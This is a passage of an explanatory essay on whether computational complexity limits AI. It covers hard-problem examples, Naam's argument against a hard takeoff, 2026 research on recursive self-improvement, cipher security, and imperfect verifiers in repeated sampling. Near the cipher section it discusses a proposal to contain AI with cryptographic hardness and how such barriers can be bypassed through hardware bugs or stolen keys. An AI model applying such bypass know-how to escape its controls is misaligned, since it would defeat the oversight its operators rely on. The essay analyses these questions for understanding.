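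Engineers can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person until someone paints lines on the floor.

Typical instances aren't always easy, though. Random 3-SAT formulas usually have a solution below about 4.3 clauses per variable and usually have none above it. Near that ratio, programs that can solve industrial formulas with millions of variables can fail to determine whether a random formula with a thousand variables has a solution. Cryptographic keys depend on problems that are hard in nearly every instance, and nobody has shown that such problems must exist if P ≠ NP. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

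### The travelling salesman

Twenty cities allow about 6×10^16 different round trips, so trying them all is hopeless for any route of practical size. Even so, *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities (in this case, points on a computer chip) and proved that it is the shortest.

The solvers compute an upper and a lower limit on the length of the shortest tour. They improve a tour by swapping links, and its length is the upper limit. For the lower limit, they solve an easier problem that allows half-used links, whose answer can't be longer than the shortest tour. They then add rules that forbid impossible answers, which raises the lower limit. If the limits still don't meet, they split the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't. When the limits meet, the tour is optimal.

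The geometry of the problem explains only part of this success. For n points on a flat map, the worst-case number of steps falls from roughly 2^n to roughly 2^√n, but for 85,900 points that is still about 2^293. The rest of the success came from the instance being much easier than the worst case.

By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Finding such a route is far beyond unaided human ability, since a person writing down one place a second would need 22 days just to list the stops. But existing software is already close to the limit, and even a vastly more intelligent system could save less than five kilometres for every 10,000 travelled on this tour.

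### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence was an open problem for decades. In a common simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many of them as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

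In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted many real structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, without a fast method for every possible chain. Natural proteins are a special group because evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold quickly and reliably. If finding the right shape took exponential time, the molecule would usually fail to find it too. AlphaFold also had information that the grid model leaves out. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured, and it compared each protein with related sequences from other species, which helps because positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein.

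AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable for some proteins, such as those with few known relatives. Before AlphaFold, biologists could spend months or years of laboratory work on one structure, and nobody could reliably work out a complex structure from the sequence by thought alone. The NP-hardness result is correct for the grid model of protein folding, but it was a poor guide to how far prediction could improve.

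### Problems that are hard even to approximate

A nearly optimal answer isn't always easier to find. Suppose the distances in a travelling salesman problem can be any numbers, so that a direct link may be longer than a detour. Then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest one.

A method that always returned a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest could also answer an NP-hard question: whether a network of n nodes has a round trip that visits each node once using only existing links. To use it this way, we give every existing link a length of 1 and every missing link a length of 1,000n + 1. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, so the method must return a tour no longer than 1,000n. If it doesn't exist, every tour includes a missing link and is longer than 1,000n. The length of the returned tour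 therefore answers the question. The argument doesn't apply to road distances, because the shortest distance between two places is never longer than a route through a third.

3-SAT has a sharp limit of this kind. If every clause has three different variables, assigning true and false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight possible settings of a clause's variables makes it false. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied. On the worst formulas, such a method can therefore do essentially no better than random assignment.

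Much more time may not help either. Brunner and colleagues show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, there is a fixed fraction of clauses for which no method running in 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps can always distinguish a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment breaks at least that fraction. Here m is the number of clauses. These are worst-case results, so SAT solvers can still find assignments that satisfy every clause in many industrial formulas.

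### What quantum computers would change

A large quantum computer could find the prime factors of big numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. It could also simulate many molecules whose exact behaviour takes exponential time to calculate on ordinary machines. Researchers don't expect it to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. The best general quantum search reduces 2^n guesses to about 2^(n/2), so 1,000 times more compute would let it handle problems with 20 more elements instead of 10. The halting problem would remain unsolvable, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one given enough time.

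## The argument that hard problems will keep AI close to human level

Each hardness result covers one problem, but some writers have used such results to draw a conclusion about AI in general. They argue that if the problems that matter are computationally hard, they are hard for machines too, so even very advanced AI won't get far ahead of people.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made the best-known version of this argument by early 2014, in two guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog. He was arguing against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design better and better AIs in less and less time, and capability shoots upwards. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam objects that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more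 computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but chemists still can't calculate the exact behaviour of a system with more than a few electrons. Even their fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the system doubles in size.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, making a similar point about jobs. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and that intelligence is likewise a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in difficulty. He expected machines to take over more of these tasks, but thought there would still be plenty of work they could not do.

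Neither of them claimed that AI would stop at human level. Naam fully believes that people could build digital minds that reason as well as we do or better. The general argument is a reconstruction by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* to refute it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
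3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task earns only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that an AI would make little difference even if it became the best agent in the world. A further step extends this conclusion to all AIs together. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers all five premises questionable or false.

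### Whether the important tasks are hard

The first two premises treat a problem's worst cases as typical, but SAT solvers and record travelling-salesman tours show that some very large instances of hard problems can be solved.

Chess and Go, which Myhrvold mentioned as games that machines had already mastered, also weaken his argument. On boards of unlimited size, working out who wins at Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Programs passed the best people without solving the game because they only had to make fewer mistakes. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers, and that a machine needs only better imperfect rules of thumb than ours. If the limit applies equally to people and machines, we can't use it to predict how far apart they will be.

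The two premises hold for some tasks, such as breaking a well-designed cipher. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, but in the discussion that follows, its author expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence. The author doubts that this matters much, because there is usually another way to get the same result. For example, an attacker can read an encrypted message without solving the mathematical problem that protects it. According to Branwen, the US National Security Agency has planted hardware bugs in computers while they were in the mail, introduced back doors into software, and obtained private keys by subpoena or hacking.

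### How much further the best solver gets

Complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as how long a single step takes, but these can put one solver far ahead of another. Suppose a task of size n takes 2^n steps and a person with pencil and paper does one step a second. In an hour she can solve a task of size 11. A computer that does a billion steps a second can solve one of size 41, nearly four times as large. If the task takes n² steps instead, she can solve one of size 60 and the computer one of size 1.9 million or so.

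But the person could use the computer too, and with the same method on the same machine she would do exactly as well as an AI. To beat her, the AI needs more hardware or a better method. Branwen points out that Naam's calculations hold resources fixed, whereas a capable system may be able to obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. This reply is strong for tasks that take n² steps. For a task that cannot be done in fewer than 2^n steps, a million times more compute adds only 20 to n, so the third premise is nearly right.

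A better method can make a much larger difference, as the comparison of 2^n with 1.3^n in the previous section showed. However, a method with a better theoretical growth rate isn't always faster in practice. Branwen cites a 1993 comparison by the computer scientist Donald Knuth of two ways of organising data for a standard network problem. The one with the better growth rate ran 30–60% slower on networks of 128 points. The third premise therefore holds only for rivals who use the same method and similar hardware, or for exponential tasks on which no one has found a better method. An advanced AI might be good at finding better methods.

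### When a small advantage earns a large reward

Rewards often depend on beating someone else. The winner of a race may finish only a fraction of a second ahead, and the lowest bidder can win an entire contract. Branwen also gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning. If the company takes in $100 million and spends $96 million, cutting its costs by 2% would save $1.9 million and raise its $4 million profit by almost half.

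The example assumes that a 2% gain is still available. On some very large problems, route-planning software already finds tours so close to the shortest possible that the gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as better forecasts or better-placed warehouses.

Branwen's broadest example is the brain. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns, since a cat has over ten times as many as a mouse but isn't ten times better at anything obvious. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, have transformed the planet. This is a good counterexample to the idea that diminishing returns must have small consequences, though it's unclear how much of this is due to larger brains. Language let people pool what they learned over thousands of generations, and a person without that inheritance would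 accomplish far less.

So the fourth premise is true of some tasks and false of others. It is most likely to be false where agents compete directly and there is still room for improvement.

### Compounding

The fifth premise fails when an agent can use its advantage repeatedly. Branwen illustrates this with chess. Komodo, probably the top engine in 2016, had a rating of 3358. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Branwen treats this as the chance of winning a game and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

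The second figure comes from adding up the probabilities of each way Komodo could lose at least three games out of five, which total about 0.2% if it has a 6% chance of losing each game. But an expected score includes draws, so Komodo could also score 94% by winning 88% of its games and drawing the other 12%. It would then fail to win a match only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Although Branwen's shortcut overstates the chance of winning a single game, it understates the effect of compounding in this case.

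Much smaller advantages also add up over enough games. The table shows the chance of winning a majority of them, assuming no draws and independent games.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Small differences in reliability can also compound over a chain of steps that all have to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

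An advantage compounds only if it lasts. In business, rivals may copy a better method within months, and a player who loses repeatedly may find out why. Some decisions also come up only once. The fifth premise is reasonable in those cases, but it poorly describes trading, war, scientific research or anything else that consists of many linked decisions.

The last step of the argument, which moves from the limits of one AI to the limits of all AIs together, has a separate weakness. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years and a large population of children to choose from, while anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero onto another computer. Even if no AI ever became more capable than a skilled person, billions of cheap copies could change the world a great deal.

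### What complexity can still tell us

Branwen concludes that complexity classes are a poor guide to what people or AIs can do. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this goes too far. If you know only that one problem is sorting and another is the exact simulation of a large molecule, you can use complexity theory to predict correctly which will be harder. Despite many exceptions, problems with bad worst cases are more often difficult in practice than problems without them.

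A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests combinatorial explosion as a soft limit on intelligence. The commenter argues that however cleverly a system narrows down its options, it eventually has to try the rest one by one, as evolution does. The post's author replies that human engineers have designed engines and computer chips, which trial and error alone would almost never produce. These examples show that good judgement can greatly shorten a search, but not how much more it could be shortened.

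The complexity of a task is therefore a useful basis for a first guess. A forecaster who learns that a task is NP-hard should become more doubtful, then look at how well existing methods do on the cases people care about. Neither step shows how far human performance is below the ceiling.

### Naam's self-improving AI

Naam's original argument was about one task, designing better AI. He first supposed that the difficulty of designing an AI grows as the square of its intelligence. In that case, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

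The figure appears to come from this calculation. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team. Because difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, twice the work produces √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence. If the team's level is 1, the new AI's is 1.41, which is about 70% of 2.

Branwen objects that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself. The copy would be just as intelligent and take almost no work to make. The calculation also starts from the wrong number, since the team had already built an AI of intelligence 2. Doubling the work should therefore multiply 2, not 1, by 1.41.

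Naam corrects this in the updated post. The new AI is now about 40% more intelligent than its designer, the next one is 19% more intelligent than that, and the gains keep shrinking as the total gain approaches a doubling. To check this, suppose the team has intelligence 1 and built an AI of intelligence 2, which took 2² = 4 units of work. An AI of intelligence I can therefore do 4I units in the same time, so its successor has intelligence √(4I). Starting from 2, this gives 2.83, then 3.36, then 3.67, approaching 4, where an AI can only design its equal.

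The result depends heavily on how fast difficulty is assumed to grow. If it grows as I^p for some p above 1, the eventual gain over the first AI is a factor of 2^(1/(p−1)).

| Difficulty grows as | Gain from the first redesign | Eventual gain over the first AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 100% | no limit |
| I^1.1 | 88% | 1,024 times |
| I^1.5 | 59% | 4 times |
| I² | 41% | 2 times |
| I³ | 26% | 1.4 times |

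Naam is right that there is no runaway unless the difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. But AI can level off far above human level. In the second row, the gains shrink with each generation, yet the final AI is still about 2,000 times as intelligent as the team, in whatever units the model uses. Branwen makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a rise in intelligence matters if it ends far above us, whether or not it could have continued forever.

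The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every generation gets the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch. Real researchers build on what their predecessors learned. Suppose instead that designing an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, including all the work done by earlier generations, and that an AI of intelligence I adds I units a year. Going from I to I + 1 then takes about 2I more units, or about two years, however large I is. Intelligence rises at a constant speed, with neither a takeoff nor a plateau, even though the difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence.

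Naam's other example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those to design the next ones. This loop helped keep chips improving at a roughly constant rate and never caused a sudden takeoff. The example is good evidence that feedback loops don't always accelerate sharply, but it does little to support a low ceiling, because decades of steady doubling made computers enormously faster.

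None of these models defines a unit of intelligence. Suppose one researcher finds that design work grows as I² and that an AI's output grows in proportion to I. Another researcher, who measures the same systems on a scale J, where J = I², will find that design work grows in proportion to J and output grows as √J. The two descriptions are equivalent for every actual system. A statement about difficulty therefore means little until someone also measures, on the same scale, how much research a system can do. Naam assumed that a system's output is proportional to its intelligence, and Branwen had no measurement to replace that assumption.

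In an early reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the problem to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows accurately. Without a formal measure of intelligence, neither Naam nor his critics can derive whether the ceiling is near human level or far above it.

### Diminishing returns in 2026

By 2026, researchers could replace some of these assumptions with data. In September, Naam accepted in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was already helping to improve itself. He expects superhuman AI in areas where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

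Part of Naam's evidence comes from results that OpenAI published on its own research work. Its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam compares this with measurements from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Benchmark trends suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, should complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length for the same success rate was about 15 minutes, one-sixteenth as long.

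Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't the same. The difference is still a good reason not to read benchmark results as a measure of unaided research. But we can't use it to judge how strong the feedback is, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, works out how strong the feedback loop would have to be for growth to accelerate. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The paper measures algorithmic efficiency by how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, the percentage growth rate rises over time, even without more people or computers. If the increase is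 exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If it is less than 1%, the growth rate falls over time, although capability keeps rising.

To quantify this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On existing estimates, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate, very roughly, that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each 0.065-point gain raises research productivity by another 1%, or about 15% per full point. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% per point since coding agents came out.

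At 9%, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.585%, which leads to a smaller one, and so on. If these figures stayed constant, the loop would eventually multiply the progress that comes from added researchers and experiments by about 1/(1 − 0.585), or 2.4. A loop that can't sustain itself can therefore still speed up progress considerably.

The estimate could easily be wrong, because it relies partly on self-reported productivity. The paper also finds evidence that the figure is rising. The figure would need to grow by a factor of only about 1.7 to reach the threshold, compared with Naam's five to ten. These two careful estimates, made in the same month, differ by a factor of at least three on how much stronger the loop would have to be.

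Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute, training would still use half as much as before. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Other improvements have been much larger. Algorithmic progress cut the training time for a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years. The researchers expect AI to help more with some parts of the process than others, which would produce growth spurts that end when the remaining parts limit progress.

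*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which self-amplifying progress can end because research gets harder. It adds that organisations that share their improvements could start such progress together even if none could alone.

Other researchers expect the loop to be stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that software progress would then more likely than not accelerate. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also from Forethought, shows that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

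In October 2026, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel mainly solves problems faster. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents added little on harder problems, and the gains shrank quickly, though he acknowledges that there is less experimental evidence than he would like. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the contrary view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. An AI that copies itself avoids designing a less intelligent successor, but if Naam is right, a million copies may not be much better at designing a more intelligent one.

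In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that gave some support to the opposing view. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With much less confidence, they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

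Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, some sceptics thought rising compute spending might explain the change. METR had considered this and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

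Progress could double in speed even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, so the report doesn't settle the argument between Naam and his critics, which is now about how fast AI will move past human ability. Naam's case no longer depends on AI staying near human level, and he forecasts that AI will surpass it in some fields, including mathematics.

### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

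A separate argument from complexity would put the limit below human level. In their 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no practical method can create human-like intelligence by learning from data.

In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer can freely collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to do noticeably better than chance. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, can always find such a program when one exists, unless such methods can also solve every problem in NP.

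The proof starts from another problem that complexity theorists believe to be hard. The task is to tell, from examples produced by an unknown source, whether a short program can predict them perfectly or no short program can predict them better than chance. A general learning method would make this easy. You could run it on some of the examples, then test the program it found on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a pattern would exist. So if the original problem is hard, the learning problem must be hard too.

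Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof shows that no method can learn from every possible source, but human behaviour is one particular source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. The pattern in a hard source might be encrypted, for example, whereas human behaviour has many regularities that are much easier to find, such as grammar, habits and the tendency to answer questions.

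Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that it showed something about the behaviour of people in particular. It would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others. A neural network for images, for instance, may be biased towards classifying a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

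His objection is convincing. The theorem has the same limitation as the hardness result for protein folding, and AlphaFold succeeded despite that result. Language models already respond appropriately far more often than chance, which would be hard to explain if the theorem, with its very low standard for success, applied directly to human behaviour.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, and a system can surpass people at a task without imitating them. The first version of AlphaGo learned from human games and predicted about 55% of human experts' moves. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, predicted only about 51% of them, according to Branwen, but played far better.

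## Searching without guidance or without a reliable check

AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because every game had a clear winner, so it could learn from losing moves as well as winning ones. Many tasks offer less feedback. Search, in which a system generates and compares candidates before choosing one, helps much less when a wrong guess gives no hint about the right answer. It also helps less when the check on the candidates is unreliable.

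### When a wrong guess teaches nothing

In black-box search, each guess reveals only whether it is right. For example, a four-digit combination lock has 10,000 combinations, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

Suppose there are N options, all equally likely, and exactly one is right. If the searcher never repeats a guess, the right option is equally likely to come up first, second or at any later point. The expected number of guesses is therefore

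(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

or about N/2 when N is large. For the lock, that is about 5,000. The order of the guesses makes no difference, so a genius needs as many on average as a child who starts at 0000 and counts up.

Even a small hint can greatly shorten the search. If each wheel clicked when it reached its correct digit, a thief could set the wheels one at a time and would need at most 40 tries.

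Encryption keys are the most important practical case. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values (about 3.4 × 10^38). At 10^18 guesses a second, finding the key would take about 5 × 10^12 years on average, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A million-fold speed-up would reduce this to about 5 million years.

If guessing speed kept rising fourfold every year, as the compute for the largest training runs has, the expected time to find the key would fall to one year after about two decades. But the defender can switch to a 256-bit key, and reaching the same point would then take another 64 years of such growth. With AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, using the longer key takes only about 40% more computation.

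Without guidance, the best any searcher can do is avoid repeating a guess. People can already do this, so a computer cannot need fewer guesses than a person on average. Computers make far more guesses per second, but still too few to matter against a 128-bit key.

### The quantum speed-up and its limit

Lov Grover's 1996 general quantum search, mentioned earlier, finds the right one of N options in about 0.79 × √N steps. For a 128-bit key, this is about 1.4 × 10^19 steps instead of 1.7 × 10^38 guesses. The steps must be done one after another, so a machine that did a million a second would need about 460,000 years. Dividing the keys among a million such machines would make the search only 1,000 times faster, because each machine's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches.

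Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that a quantum computer searching N options without guidance needs at least roughly √N queries to find the right answer reliably. Their argument compares a box that contains no right answer with one that does. A quantum computer can include many options in a single query, but the weights it gives them must add up to 1. Over T queries the weights add up to T, so at least one of the N options gets a total weight of at most T/N. If that option is the right answer, it changes the machine's final state by at most about 2T/√N, because an option's influence on each query depends on the square root of its weight. Unless T is roughly as large as √N, the machine can't reliably tell the two boxes apart.

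A 256-bit key would therefore still require about 2^128 quantum steps.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search over a finite set of options. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to those options, all search methods that never repeat a guess do equally well, including random choice.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order you open them in, you find a 1 in the first box in four arrangements, and within two boxes in six. Opening one box doesn't help you predict the next, because the next box contains a 1 in exactly half of the remaining arrangements.

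This "no free lunch" theorem has little bearing on real problems, because almost all possible assignments look like random noise, while real problems tend to have regularities. Making a wing slightly longer, for example, usually changes its lift only slightly. A method that exploits such regularities does better than random search on problems that have them. It does worse on patternless problems, but hardly anyone needs to solve those. AlphaFold and SAT solvers also succeeded by using structure that a black-box search would ignore.

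### Why a real cipher is not a black box

The calculation for the 128-bit key assumes that an attacker can only guess. Real attackers can also study the cipher, and nobody has proved that this won't help them. After more than two decades of study, the best published attack on the full 128-bit version of AES is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Codebreakers have broken other encryption systems. The German Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, far too many to try in the 1940s. But it never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers locate a phrase they guessed was in a message. Their machines could then use the phrase to rule out huge numbers of settings at once. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate for a new US encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core.

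The security of ciphers is a conjecture. Proving it for keys of growing length would also prove that P ≠ NP. An AI far better at mathematics than any living person might find a fast attack on AES, or no such attack might exist.

Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 opinion piece, proposes containing AI with hard problems, as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers. It argues that such barriers would hold however intelligent the AI was, though it acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved. A larger difficulty is that attackers can bypass the hard problem, as the National Security Agency has done with hardware bugs and stolen keys. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that attackers can reuse the work of breaking one number against everyone who uses it. People also choose bad passwords. If software derives a 128-bit key from one of a million common passwords,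 an attacker who knows the method needs about 500,000 guesses on average.

### When the check makes mistakes

Anyone who finds the right key to an encrypted message can usually tell, because the message becomes readable. A language model's answers are often hard to judge. A model can quickly write 1,000 versions of a program, but choosing one that works is difficult. Whatever makes that choice is called a verifier, which could be a set of software tests, another model or a person.

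Suppose a system draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the rate at which correct ones pass and f the rate at which wrong ones pass. A single candidate is correct and passes with probability p·t. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·f. Rejected candidates have no effect on later draws, so the probability that the accepted candidate is correct is

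p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Of every 1,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 100 correct candidates and 45 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted candidates are correct. Drawing more samples does not raise that percentage.

If the system can draw only N samples, it might not find one that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer is then the limit above multiplied by [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s is the share of all candidates that pass (0.145 in the example).

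| Samples allowed | Correct, if 5% of wrong answers pass | Correct, with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% |
| 20 | 66% | 88% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |

For the first few samples, the imperfect verifier is almost as good as a perfect one, so a developer who tested only up to five samples could easily expect the improvement to continue.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p, and passing the check multiplies them by t/f. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9. On a harder problem, where one candidate in 1,000 is correct, an answer accepted by the same check is correct only 2% of the time.

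This limit depends on both the model and the verifier. A programmer who gets 80% of such tasks right on the first attempt outperforms the 69% system, however much compute the system uses. With the same verifier, a stronger model that gets half its candidates right would reach 95% and outperform the programmer. The 69% plateau is therefore well below the highest accuracy possible on these tasks.

### Experiments on repeated sampling

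Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated sampling improved the results of models of that time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, it produced at least one solution that passed the tests for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system then available solved 43%.

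Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is what a system could score with a perfect verifier. On a set of competition mathematics problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. There was no test suite to check the answers, so the researchers tried several common ways of choosing an answer from the samples, including majority voting and a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in score from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

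The model nearly always produced the right answer in at least one attempt, but the selection methods missed it more than half the time. When the researchers read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on easier problems, they found that over 90% were sound. The correct answers were therefore not just lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

A verifier can't help when a model never produces a right answer, as with GPT-5's failed retries on FrontierMath. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the problems from a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts each.

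Majority voting levels off because more samples make it more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With a few samples, the right answer sometimes wins the vote. With thousands, it almost never wins, even though it almost certainly appears among the samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that voting accuracy tends towards the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. They reanalysed Brown and colleagues' samples on grade-school word problems and found 100% coverage but only 87% accuracy from voting. For a smaller model on harder problems, voting accuracy had levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88% with 256.

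Voting can still work when the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and its errors are spread thinly over dozens of other answers, the right answer gets the most votes.

### When wrong programs pass

Software tests are better verifiers than a vote, but they can also accept wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using two sets of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. When a weaker model's program passed the original tests, it was more likely to be wrong. Several weaker models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

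The researchers then added a penalty for wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. This happens because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the later attempts go to tasks on which p is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

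Iyengar later reported an apparently opposite pattern. On one of the same sets of tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. He describes this as replicating the 2024 result, but he measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.02, a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and every correct program passes. The strong model's wrong programs pass 15 times as often, but 97% of its accepted programs are correct, compared with 85% for the weak model.

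Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in one set of tests. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The team had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28 defects.

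When a verifier wrongly rejects correct solutions, extra attempts can often make up for it, as long as some correct ones pass. With only one attempt, though, a strict verifier can be worse than none. In Iyengar's test on software repairs, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the problems with one attempt each, but only 25.1% when a verifier discarded the repairs that looked doubtful.

### Whether more checking helps

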